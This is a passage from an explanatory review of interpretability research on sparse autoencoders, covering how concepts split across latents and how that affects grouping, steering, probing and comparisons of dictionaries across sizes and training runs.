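One automated method uses a language model to pick out the main concepts in the original prompt and write four or five related prompts, called probes. Fixed rules then give each latent a role according to where it is most active. A latent that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word. One that peaks on function words such as "is" and "the", and lies in layer 7 or later, promotes a nearby content word. One whose activity spreads across the whole prompt represents a relationship, and most of the rest represent broader concepts. The method names each latent after the content word it detects or promotes, then merges latents with the same role and name into a supernode.

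A researcher can trace every assignment to a rule, which is harder when a language model does the grouping. But people still had to write the rules, and Birardi and Paulo adjusted the cut-offs by hand on a few pilot graphs. They did not measure how much different values would change the groups. An earlier post on the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes the human input as limited to checking the list of concepts. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words. The groups for a French prompt made no sense until the researchers added French words to the list.

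To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo performed swaps like the one from Texas to California. They suppressed the groups for one answer, amplified those for another, and counted a success if the model's continuation contained the first piece of the new answer. For comparison, they did the same with random latents from the same layers, and with the most influential latents in the graph regardless of their group:

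| Task | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random latents | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups clearly contain latents that matter for the answer. But the percentages are inflated because they count the best result for each swap across up to seven combinations of groups, such as state and capital without city, and several intervention strengths. When the researchers used the state and capital groups for every swap at one fixed strength, 43.6% succeeded. Adding the city group reduced this to 31.5%. A few of the successes are also doubtful. One swap between paintings counted as a success even though the name "Claude" never rose above about 6% and the original painter's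 name stayed dominant.

The comparison with random latents tests whether the groups contain the right latents, not whether those latents are divided correctly between groups. Each swap changes everything labelled as related to a state, a capital or a city, so splitting the Texas latents into two supernodes, or merging two existing supernodes, would not affect the result as long as the same latents changed. To test the divisions, the researchers would need to compare their groups with another grouping of the same latents. They did not do this, saying that the field has no standard method for clustering latents.

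Labels can also be misleading. The researchers tried to make the model name the founder of Oculus by amplifying the latents in its "company" group, but the model continued with "Rift", the name of the company's headset. They suggest that the group represents the product more than the company.

### Comparing automated groups with human ones

Birardi and Paulo compared their groups for the Dallas prompt with a human annotation on Neuronpedia. The annotator had put 21 latents into five supernodes, while the automated method put 458 into eight. The automated groups accounted for 53% of the influence that flows from the prompt to the output, compared with 30% for the human groups. A larger share is unsurprising because the automated groups contain about 22 times as many latents.

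In the swap test, the researchers tried to make the model answer "Austin" for each of the other 49 states. Amplifying the automated groups worked for 40 states and amplifying the human ones for 38, a difference too small to mean much. In both cases they suppressed latents from the automated groups, because no human annotations existed for the other states. Two very different groupings of the same graph passed the test about equally well, so passing it cannot show that either is correct.

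Patel and colleagues made a broader comparison on 15 human-annotated graphs. They had a language model describe each supernode, then used the description in two tests. In the first, a language model was given descriptions of ten latents and had to pick the only one that belonged to the supernode. In the second, it was given ten texts and had to pick the five that activated the supernode's latents.

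| Grouping | Right latent | Right texts | Latents per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automated, 50 most influential latents | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automated, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | not given |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | not applicable |

The automated groups do much better on the test with latents, but this test favours them. The pipeline groups latents by their written descriptions, and the test measures whether those descriptions fit together, whereas people may also have used other information, such as the links in the graph. The wrong answers in the test were latents that the grouping had left out. A human annotator who groups only a few dozen latents leaves out many that would also fit, which makes the test harder. When the pipeline has processed every latent, those left over are mostly ones it classified as irrelevant,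 which probably explains the jump to 93.4%. On the test with texts, human and automated groups score almost the same.

Groupings with similar scores can still differ. On one prompt about the season after spring, the pipeline had a group for saying "summer", while the human annotator had a broader one for seasons and times of year. On another, about the languages of Mexico and the US, the pipeline separated countries, nationalities and languages more finely than the annotator did. Either level of detail could be reasonable, depending on what the researcher wants to explain. Each graph in the comparison had only one human grouping, so the study does not measure how much two people would differ.

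Addition is a stricter test because earlier work had already identified a mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along parallel paths, including one that calculates the last digit exactly and others that estimate the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues applied their pipeline to about 200 addition problems in Gemma 2 2B. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups it produced had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most of the others were for tokens in the problem, such as particular digits or the plus sign, or for outputting a number.

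Patel and colleagues attribute the result to labels that were too coarse, though Gemma 2 2B might not add in quite the same way as Claude. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on the test with latents and 70% on the test with texts. The latents in each group shared something, such as a digit they all respond to, but not what a researcher would need to know to explain how the model adds.

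## What does splitting do to conclusions about a model?

Researchers often pick a latent by its label and treat it as the whole idea the label names. If the latent captures only part of the idea, they will miss many cases of it and underestimate how much the model relies on the idea. Grouping the related latents can correct these mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones.

### Missed cases and false alarms

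Suppose a researcher tests a latent labelled "positive sentiment" on 10,000 sentences, of which 1,000 are positive. The latent activates on 300 of the positive sentences and on 75 others. Its precision is 80%, so the label will look right to anyone who reads the sentences that activate it. But its recall is only 30%, and someone who reads only those sentences won't see the 700 positive ones it misses.

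An obvious remedy is to count the idea as present if any latent in a group is active. How well this works depends on how the latents overlap. The table assumes that each latent is active on 300 positive sentences and has 75 false alarms, none of them shared with another latent.

| Detector | Positive sentences found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 300 | 75 | 30% | 80% |
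| Three fragments that never overlap | 900 | 225 | 90% | 80% |
| Ten latents that overlap at random | 972 | 750 | 97% | 56% |

With a clean split, recall triples and precision stays the same. When the latents overlap on the positive sentences but have different false alarms, each new latent adds mostly false alarms. The tenth adds about 12 new positive sentences and 75 false alarms.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in a small transformer that plays a game where it sorts shapes into four buckets and has to work out a hidden rule from its mistakes. For each shape and each bucket, they grouped all latents with a precision of at least 80%. On average, these groups were active on 89.2% of the decisions they should have detected, but their precision was only 61.7%. The groups for buckets had 100% recall and 51.3% precision.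 If the transformer used the four buckets equally often, a bucket's group was also active on nearly a third of the decisions about other buckets.

Choosing the group more selectively helps. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for two image models, using images that people had annotated. Their procedure picks the latent that best matches an attribute, sets aside the images it covers, then picks the latent that best matches the rest. It favours precision over recall and stops when another latent would not raise the group's F1 score. The resulting groups consistently matched the annotations better than single latents did.

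However, requiring only one active latent works when a concept is split across similar latents, not when it combines different ones. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, which an SAE might represent with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Their rule would also accept striped wings and plain bellies, because it doesn't require both latents to be active.

They also found that larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably when a single attribute of an image changed. Some of the better matching is due to chance, because a larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

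A group can still miss cases because a latent that is active on a simple input may be inactive on a more complicated one. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested this on artificial data by comparing the latents active on two features separately with those active on both together. The two sets mostly matched. But when the data had only ten features, some of the expected latents were inactive on the combination, while hardly any unexpected ones were active. A group chosen on short, simple sentences could similarly miss cases in longer ones.

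Low recall can come from splitting, but it can also occur because the dictionary has no latent for the missing cases. In that case, grouping latents cannot recover the feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

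Results also depend on the sparsity setting. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), another test on artificial data, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, as in the first-letter tests. At its best L0, the best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained directly on the activations.

### What the labels leave out

A label describes the texts that activate a latent but doesn't indicate which cases it misses. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters, so the script of a sentence can be changed without changing anything else.

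Karne chose latents from Google's Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. These latents were inactive on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. This figure is an upper bound, because the selection favoured latents that are active in English and Russian. The latents were also inactive on Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on Serbian in Latin letters.

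Someone who uses a latent labelled "violent content" to monitor a model could therefore miss violent content in Serbian. Karne did not test whether other latents cover the missing cases, which would mean the idea is split by language, or whether no latent does.

Similar labels can also belong to latents with quite different directions. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, list some latents from Gemma 2 2B with their closest neighbours among the candidates for a steering task:

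| Latent | Neighbour | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| strong frustration or anger | profanity and strong negative emotions | 0.20 |
| strong frustration or anger | strong negative reactions to people or ideas | 0.19 |
| differing values in relationships | women's health issues in the workplace | 0.54 |
| differing values in relationships | technical errors in programming | 0.44 |

The latents for anger look like fragments of one idea, but their cosine similarities are too low to meet any of the cut-offs described earlier. The pairs with higher similarities have labels with little in common. Grouping latents by label would therefore produce different groups from grouping them by direction.

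### Effects spread too thin

Suppose positive sentiment raises the score of a model's recommendation by 0.40 on average, but is split across ten latents that contribute 0.04 each. A researcher who ignores effects below 0.05 will discard all ten and keep an unrelated latent with an effect of 0.06, even though the total effect of positive sentiment is more than six times as large.

This can happen in two ways. In an ideal split, only one of the ten fragments is active on each prompt. Each fragment has the full effect of 0.40 when it is active, but its average is 0.04 because it is inactive on nine prompts out of ten. The researcher can correct for this by averaging only over prompts on which the latent is active, but this also gives prominence to latents that matter on very few prompts. If all ten fragments are active together, each has an effect of 0.04 on every prompt, and the researcher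 can see the total only by grouping them before applying the cut-off.

Splitting can distort rankings as well as cut-offs. To choose latents for steering, researchers often score them by how much their average activity differs between two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. A fragment that is rarely active gets a low score even if its direction is ideal. Liu and colleagues compared latents in Gemma 2 2B with the direction of a linear probe for sentiment. The most similar latents were near the top of the ranking, but several low-ranked ones were also very similar to the probe, which Liu and colleagues attribute to splitting.

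### A yes-or-no property in ten pieces

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives the clearest example of a simple property split into many features. The paper examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. This task is called indirect object identification, and earlier research had worked out much of how the model does it. Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

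Since they knew the attributes, the researchers could build a feature for each value without an SAE. They took the average activation over prompts with that value and subtracted the average over all prompts:

$$u_v=\mathbb{E}[x\mid \text{value}=v]-\mathbb{E}[x]$$

To change the value from $v$ to $v'$, the researchers replaced the activation $x$ with $x-u_v+u_{v'}$. In more than 80% of cases, this single swap gave the same prediction as copying in the activation from a prompt that had the new value.

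They then trained SAEs on activations from the same task. In a part of the model that helps choose the name to copy, the SAEs spread the order of the names (the either-or property mentioned earlier) over at least ten barely overlapping latents with no evident theme. Someone who inspected one of these latents would have no reason to connect it with the order of the names.

SAEs trained from other random starting points, or on other data, had latents for the order that were more alike than chance would predict, so the split was not just an accident of one training run. Makelov and colleagues add that the split may not be a failure of the SAE, because the sparsest description of the activations might not include the order as a whole.

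The SAEs were also worse for editing. For each prompt, an algorithm chose up to six latents to remove or add. This could change the order of the names, but it took more changes than swapping $u_v$ for $u_{v'}$ and replaced more of the activation. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more changes, which sometimes replaced almost the whole reconstruction. They did only about as well as SAEs that were trained on the task but whose directions were random and stayed fixed during training.

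Splitting alone does not explain these results. If the fragments never overlapped, only one would be active on a given prompt, so removing it and adding one fragment for the opposite order would be enough.

### What a count of latents measures

The same experiment shows why the number of latents for a topic is a poor measure of its importance to the model. The activations that produced ten or more latents for the order of the names also contained information about both names. Removing this information for either name changed the model's preference for the right answer by a similar amount, but the SAEs had many clear latents for the name that appears once and few for the repeated name.

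Makelov and colleagues traced the difference to the lengths of the directions. The directions for the name that appears once were slightly longer than those for the repeated name, so capturing them reduced the reconstruction error more. When the researchers shortened them, more latents for the repeated name appeared. Someone who only counted latents would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model makes little use of the repeated name.

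Dictionary size also affects how many latents a concept gets, as the base64 latents showed. If one SAE has 40 latents about deception and another has 10, the first may be larger or have been trained on more varied examples of deception. Even within one dictionary, 40 latents for deception and 10 for honesty would not show that the model represents deception in more detail. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the model's features into several latents.

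### Removing and steering

Removing one fragment may leave the idea largely intact. If two latents each supply half of the positive sentiment on a prompt, the model may produce the same output with only one of them. In a clean split, removing the latent for enjoyment has its full effect on remarks about enjoyment and none on remarks about gratitude, so the result depends on which remarks the researcher tests.

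*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of latents for an AI assistant's personas, found in a preliminary check that removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour linked to it. Splitting is one possible explanation. The paper also points out that the model can read the same information at several tokens, so removing a latent at one token leaves the others unaffected. A weak effect is therefore not enough to show that the idea is split.

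The researchers argue that steering avoids the problem because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several. This is right if all the fragments share one direction, since adding any of them then has the same result. If they share only part of their direction, a group can do better. Suppose $n$ fragments have directions

$$d_i=c\,u+s\,v_i,\qquad c^2+s^2=1$$

where $u$ is the part they share, each $v_i$ belongs to one fragment, and all these directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Two fragments then have a cosine similarity of $c^2$, and the sum of all $n$ has a cosine with $u$ of

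$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+s^2/n}}$$

If each pair of fragments has a cosine of 0.2, like the latents for anger, then one fragment has a cosine of 0.45 with the direction they all share. The sum of five fragments has a cosine of 0.75 with that direction, and the sum of ten has 0.85. The cosine rises because the fragments' private parts point in different directions, so they add up more slowly than the shared part. But if most of the fragments were also about food, the food direction would grow along with the sentiment direction.

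Liu and colleagues tested whether adding similar latents improves steering. Their method takes the highest-scoring latents and adds each one's nearest neighbours, measured by cosine similarity between decoder vectors, with less weight on less similar neighbours. They compared this with using the same total number of latents chosen by score alone, across four scoring methods, two models and three tasks. Adding neighbours raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, but by less than two percentage points in 19 of them. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for making Llama 2 7B less toxic. On a third, larger model, Gemma 3 12B, adding neighbours improved results in 11 of 12 comparisons.

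Simply using ten times as many latents did worse than the original selection, and so did combining the method's core latents with random ones. The choice of neighbours therefore matters. But the paper's tables give different baselines for the same task, so gains of one or two points are hard to rely on. The gains also may not all come from reuniting fragments. The five highest-scoring latents for toxicity in Gemma 2 2B included some labelled as being about art and medical test results. The study also compares one group of latents with another, rather than a single latent with a group.

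Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, steered with single latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. They generated sentences that varied in sentiment, tense, topic and grammatical voice. Most latents responded to only one of these properties, but each property was spread over many latents. A classifier typically stopped improving after about ten latents.

When the researchers steered with the best latent for one property, the other properties changed too. On average, the intended change was between 0.25 and 0.84 times as large as all the unintended changes added together, depending on the model and the SAE. The researchers steered at five times the latent's highest normal activity, which may have made the side effects worse. But the result shows that a latent can respond to one idea and still affect several.

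Merging fragments may not fix this. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. A group chosen because it detects positive sentiment may therefore work poorly for making the model produce it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also reports that single latents rarely have a stable effect along one direction. Intervening on a fact could move the output in several directions, and operations such as copying a word depended on the prompt.

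### Comparisons with simple probes

If splitting makes latents poor detectors, a linear probe trained on the whole activation should do better, because it can use everything the fragments share. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of the two for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round the model's refusals. They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others, along with harmless requests that looked harmful.

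The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent did not fit even the training examples well. Groups of about 20 latents fitted those examples well but did clearly worse than the probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

This pattern is what we would expect if harmful intent were split, but Smith and colleagues did not estimate how much of the gap comes from splitting or absorption. They list four possible causes:

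- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.
- The SAE may not learn the relevant concepts cleanly.
- Some of the concepts may be missing from the dictionary.
- The SAE may represent misleading patterns in the training data just as well as the real signal.

They suspect a mixture. Splitting and absorption would belong to the second cause.

One of their results does separate splitting from lost information. They trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which add all the fragments back together. On the new jailbreaks, these probes scored 0.039 to 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Splitting cannot explain this difference, so the SAEs must have lost some information the probes used.

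Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test is weak evidence of how well SAEs separate concepts. He expected that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes an advantage over ordinary ones. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, replied that his doubts rested on several failed applications and known problems such as absorption, composition and missing features. He also thought that a large gap showed that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

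*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset. Smith and colleagues report that the paper found SAE probes did better on simple datasets for which the SAE had one highly relevant latent. This is consistent with splitting, although harder datasets could differ in other ways.

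Mueller and colleagues say that AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, shows that SAEs are generally worse for steering than probes and differences between average activations. Liu and colleagues say AxBench tests individual latents, which would put any split concept at a disadvantage. When they tested groups of latents, SAEs often did better than both simple methods. On Llama 2 7B, the best group steered sentiment successfully in 66.9% of cases, compared with 47.6% for a probe direction. On Gemma 2 2B, however, a difference between average activations was slightly better than every SAE method at making the model follow the intended source when its sources of information conflicted.

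Mueller and colleagues are the most direct in attributing the poor performance of single latents to splitting. Probes tracked the four properties they studied much better than the best single latents did. But a simple classifier using all the latents could recover the properties almost perfectly, and most latents concerned only one property. They concluded that single latents usually fell short because several latents shared the same property, not because each latent mixed several properties. They used simple artificial sentences, so this conclusion may not hold for something like harmful intent.

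### When the fragments can be added back together

In an online discussion of combined features, one researcher argued that too much splitting is better than too little, because circuit analysis still works when a feature is split into smaller pieces. A latent that mixes praise with food does seem worse than two latents that each capture part of praise. A researcher can add the two partial latents together, but can't tell from the mixed latent's activity alone whether praise or food is present.

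Mueller and colleagues provide some support for this. When they steered with two latents at once, the change was almost exactly the sum of the changes from each alone. But they tested pairs of latents for different properties, not fragments of a single property. Side effects would presumably add up as well.

In an ideal split, the sum of the split latents recovers the broad latent exactly. With absorption, as Suvorikova and colleagues show, the latents together contribute the same as before, but the group also includes everything else about "delicious". This matters little for detecting positive remarks, but it matters more for removing sentiment, because the model also loses the information that the remark is about food.

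Combinations need subtraction as well as addition. Let $p$ and $n$ be the directions for praise and criticism, and $f$ and $s$ those for food and staff. If the dictionary has an equally strong latent for each combination, a researcher can cancel the topics:

$$(p+f)+(p+s)-(n+f)-(n+s)=2(p-n)$$

If the latent for criticism of staff is missing, the result is $2p-n+s$, which steers the model towards talking about staff as well as towards praise.

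The researcher also has to find the fragments. Labelled examples help, but they reveal only the fragments active on them, and they could be used to train a probe instead. Missed fragments may explain why the groups of 20 latents did worse on new jailbreaks. If the SAE splits harmful intent by the style of the request, latents selected on four jailbreaks may miss the ones for two others, while a probe can use the direction they all share. Smith and colleagues did not test this explanation. Selecting latents again on the new jailbreaks would show whether the missing fragments are in the dictionary.

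## Are the fragments the model's own units or products of the tool?

Merging fragments makes sense if the SAE has split something the model treats as one thing, but it discards real detail if the model distinguishes the fragments. Researchers disagree about which is the case. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that larger dictionaries come closer to the model's real features. Leask and colleagues argued that no dictionary size gives the right set. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a right set exists, and that a large enough dictionary finds broad and narrow features together if enough latents can be active at once.

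### True features in tight clusters

Bricken and colleagues proposed that a model has a definite set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A dictionary with too few latents for a cluster covers it with one broad latent, and a larger dictionary replaces that latent with several narrower ones. On this view, splitting brings the dictionary closer to the model's true features.

The clusters would exist because features with similar effects need similar directions. Suppose a model has separate features for full stops in novels, legal texts and computer code. A space and a capital letter usually follow a full stop, so these features push the output in much the same way. The model would give them nearly the same direction, and a small dictionary could not separate them.

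If this is right, the choice of dictionary size matters less than it seems, because a small dictionary summarizes a large one. The conjecture also explains some odd latents in the smallest dictionaries, which were active on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. Such a feature would be of little use in this part of the network, since the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without it. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the next token. The single "P" latent in the smallest dictionaries probably combined these.

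Their best evidence is that narrower latents also predict different words. The general latent for "the" in mathematical writing made "denominator" more likely as the next word, while the narrower latent for "the" in machine learning writing made "dataset" more likely. If the larger dictionary had divided the inputs arbitrarily, we would not expect its latents' effects on the output to match their topics so well.

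They also trained a second small model from a different random starting point and compared the two models' latents. A typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other model, while the figure for a typical neuron was 0.46. They took no firm position on whether models really consist of features, but saw the latents' higher correlation as a sign that features exist beyond a single model.

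However, both findings are also what we would expect if the narrow latents were combinations, as Till suggested. In a single-layer model, a latent acts on the output almost directly, so its effect on the scores of the next tokens is approximately $Wd$, where $d$ is its direction and $W$ is a fixed matrix. Let $t$ be the direction for the word "the" and $m$ the direction for machine learning. A latent that combines them has the effect

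$$W(t+m)=Wt+Wm$$

The first term favours nouns and the second favours words about machine learning, so "dataset" gets a high score from both. The latent predicts the right words even if the model has no feature for "the" in machine learning. To show that the model has such a feature, researchers would need to find an effect of the pair that its parts do not produce on their own.

The agreement between the two models has a similar weakness. If both models represent "the" and machine learning separately, the same sparsity penalty could combine them the same way in both dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the method itself might create universal latents, if it did so consistently.

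### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues set three requirements for a dictionary to contain the model's basic units, which they called canonical. The set of features must be unique, with no equally good alternative; complete, with no feature missing; and atomic, with no feature that divides into simpler ones. They designed separate tests for completeness and atomicity.

To test completeness, they moved latents between the eight GPT-2 small dictionaries described earlier, which range in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, a method they called stitching. It works because all the dictionaries reconstruct activations by adding up directions in the same space, so a latent from one can contribute to another's reconstruction without adjustment.

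Let $r$ be the part of an activation that the smaller dictionary fails to rebuild, and suppose the added latent contributes $a\,d$. The squared error then changes by

$$\lVert r-a\,d\rVert^2-\lVert r\rVert^2=a^2-2a\,(r\cdot d)$$

Adding the latent lowers the error if the smaller dictionary was missing more than half of what the latent contributes. If the smaller dictionary already supplied most of it, the stitched dictionary includes the same information twice and the error rises. Leask and colleagues called latents that lower the error novel latents and those that raise it reconstruction latents. They used the cosine cut-off of 0.7 to sort the latents quickly.

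Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the same work, give the results of adding each latent from the dictionary of 1,536 to the one with 768:

| Closest match in the smaller dictionary | Latents | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 0.7 or less (novel) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Cosine above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the latents counted as novel reduced the smaller dictionary's error when added to it, but so did about a third of those counted as redundant. Adding all 657 novel latents together reduced the error by almost 10%.

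The smaller dictionary was incomplete because it had no latent for "make sure", not even a coarse one that could split. Its average error was 0.59 higher on inputs where the larger dictionary's "make sure" latent is active than on other inputs. For the larger dictionary, the difference was only 0.29.

To insert reconstruction latents, Leask and colleagues first removed the matching latents from the smaller dictionary. These swaps usually left fewer latents active on each input. By alternating additions and swaps, the researchers moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288. A larger dictionary therefore captures new information and also describes old information more sparsely.

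Some of the swaps looked like ordinary splitting. Bussmann and Leask report that one latent for weekdays in the smallest dictionary corresponded to separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary with 49,152 latents. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the directions for single days. Other swaps involved the combination latents described earlier, each of which resembles several latents in the smaller dictionary.

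The equation above suggests that such overlap may be common in Gemma Scope. If only one latent in the smaller dictionary overlaps with the added one, the error should start to rise at a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The error started to rise near that value in GPT-2 small, but at about 0.4 in Gemma Scope. Three latents at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of 0.41 to the added latent, would together supply half of its contribution, so the error would start to rise at 0.41. Leask and colleagues did not test this explanation.

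The conjecture about true features predicts that small dictionaries will be incomplete. But the combinations are a problem for it, because they mean a larger dictionary can find missing features while making others less basic. Similarly, a commenter on the post said that a dictionary of any one size may split some features too finely while still missing rarer ones.

### Breaking latents into parts

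Leask and colleagues used the second SAE described earlier, which reconstructs the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 small dictionary, to test whether latents are atomic. They called it a meta-SAE and its 2,304 latents meta-latents.

Many of the parts it found make sense:

| Latent | Its parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
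| Rugby | sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The researchers tested the descriptions on 1,000 latents. For each one, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, read descriptions of the meta-latents that make up the latent, then tried to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so the general topic would often have been enough to rule them out.

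The meta-latents also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of a similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. So latents in the large dictionary are roughly sums of latents like those in a small one.

The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained. The Einstein latent, for example, may contain something that its listed parts do not, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Researchers also choose the meta-SAE's size and sparsity, as they do for any SAE, so its parts may be no more basic than the latents it breaks up.

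Fragments that share parts could still be the model's own features. Bricken and colleagues expected features in a cluster to have similar directions because they have similar effects. A meta-SAE trained on such a cluster would find a shared part whether the model combined simpler features or had several distinct features that push the output the same way.

Leask and colleagues left open whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They advised choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. In their tests with classifiers that used a single latent, the best size varied by dataset.

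### Dictionaries that differ only by random seed

A canonical set would also have to be unique, so two training runs on the same data should produce the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A latent counted as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with cos
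ine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on new text. Its alignment with the latent paired with it in the other SAE was only 0.10. Each run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a full list of the features the model uses.

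The share of latents that recur varies widely between studies. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared SAEs on several models, including Gemma 3. All used a cut-off of 0.7:

| Study | Model | Latents matched between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 94% |
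| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small | about 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3 and others | 1.1–3.9% |

Part of the difference comes from the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues used a sparsity penalty, while the others mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the L1 penalty agreed more between seeds. The lowest figures come from a stricter rule that matches two latents only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. That rule alone probably does not explain the low figures, since Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches when they switched to one-to-one matching.

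A cut-off can also hide agreement between runs. *Beyond SAEs* describes a latent whose cosines with its counterparts in two other runs were 0.65 and 0.79. All three latents were active on the same kind of text, but the pair at 0.65 would fail the test.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that researchers have been too pessimistic. They paired the latents of two TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. However, the average could be 0.80 even if 40% of latents fell below the 0.7 cut-off.

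Song and colleagues also adapted a proof that two TopK SAEs must find the same dictionary under ideal conditions. Both must rebuild the data perfectly, and no two different sets of $k$ active latents may give the same sum. The data must also include a special set of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples, where $m$ is the number of latents. For 16,384 latents with 32 active, this is about $10^{200}$. The proof shows that a large dictionary can be unique in principle, but it gives no reason to expect real training runs to agree. In their artificial data, TopK SAEs came much closer to the true directions than SAEs with an L1 penalty did, with average cosines of 0.97 and 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking for agreement between seeds on real models.

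### What unstable latents have in common

A latent that does not recur across runs may still describe something in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, taken together, covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently. Similarly, two perpendicular directions define a plane, and so does the same pair rotated by 30 degrees within it. If the data do not favour one pair over another, different runs may learn different pairs.

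Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In such a case, the plane is a property of the data, but which latents the SAE learns for it depends on the run. The researchers note that this does not prove that every unstable latent in a language model has the same cause.

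They also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Far fewer latents were stable in this copy than in the trained model, even though automatic descriptions of its latents could still score well. This is good evidence that stable latents reflect something the model learned, because latents produced by the tool alone should have recurred in the random model too.

Unstable latents seemed to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable latents and random groups of unstable ones, making the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still harmed next-token prediction much more. Word fragments were also mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

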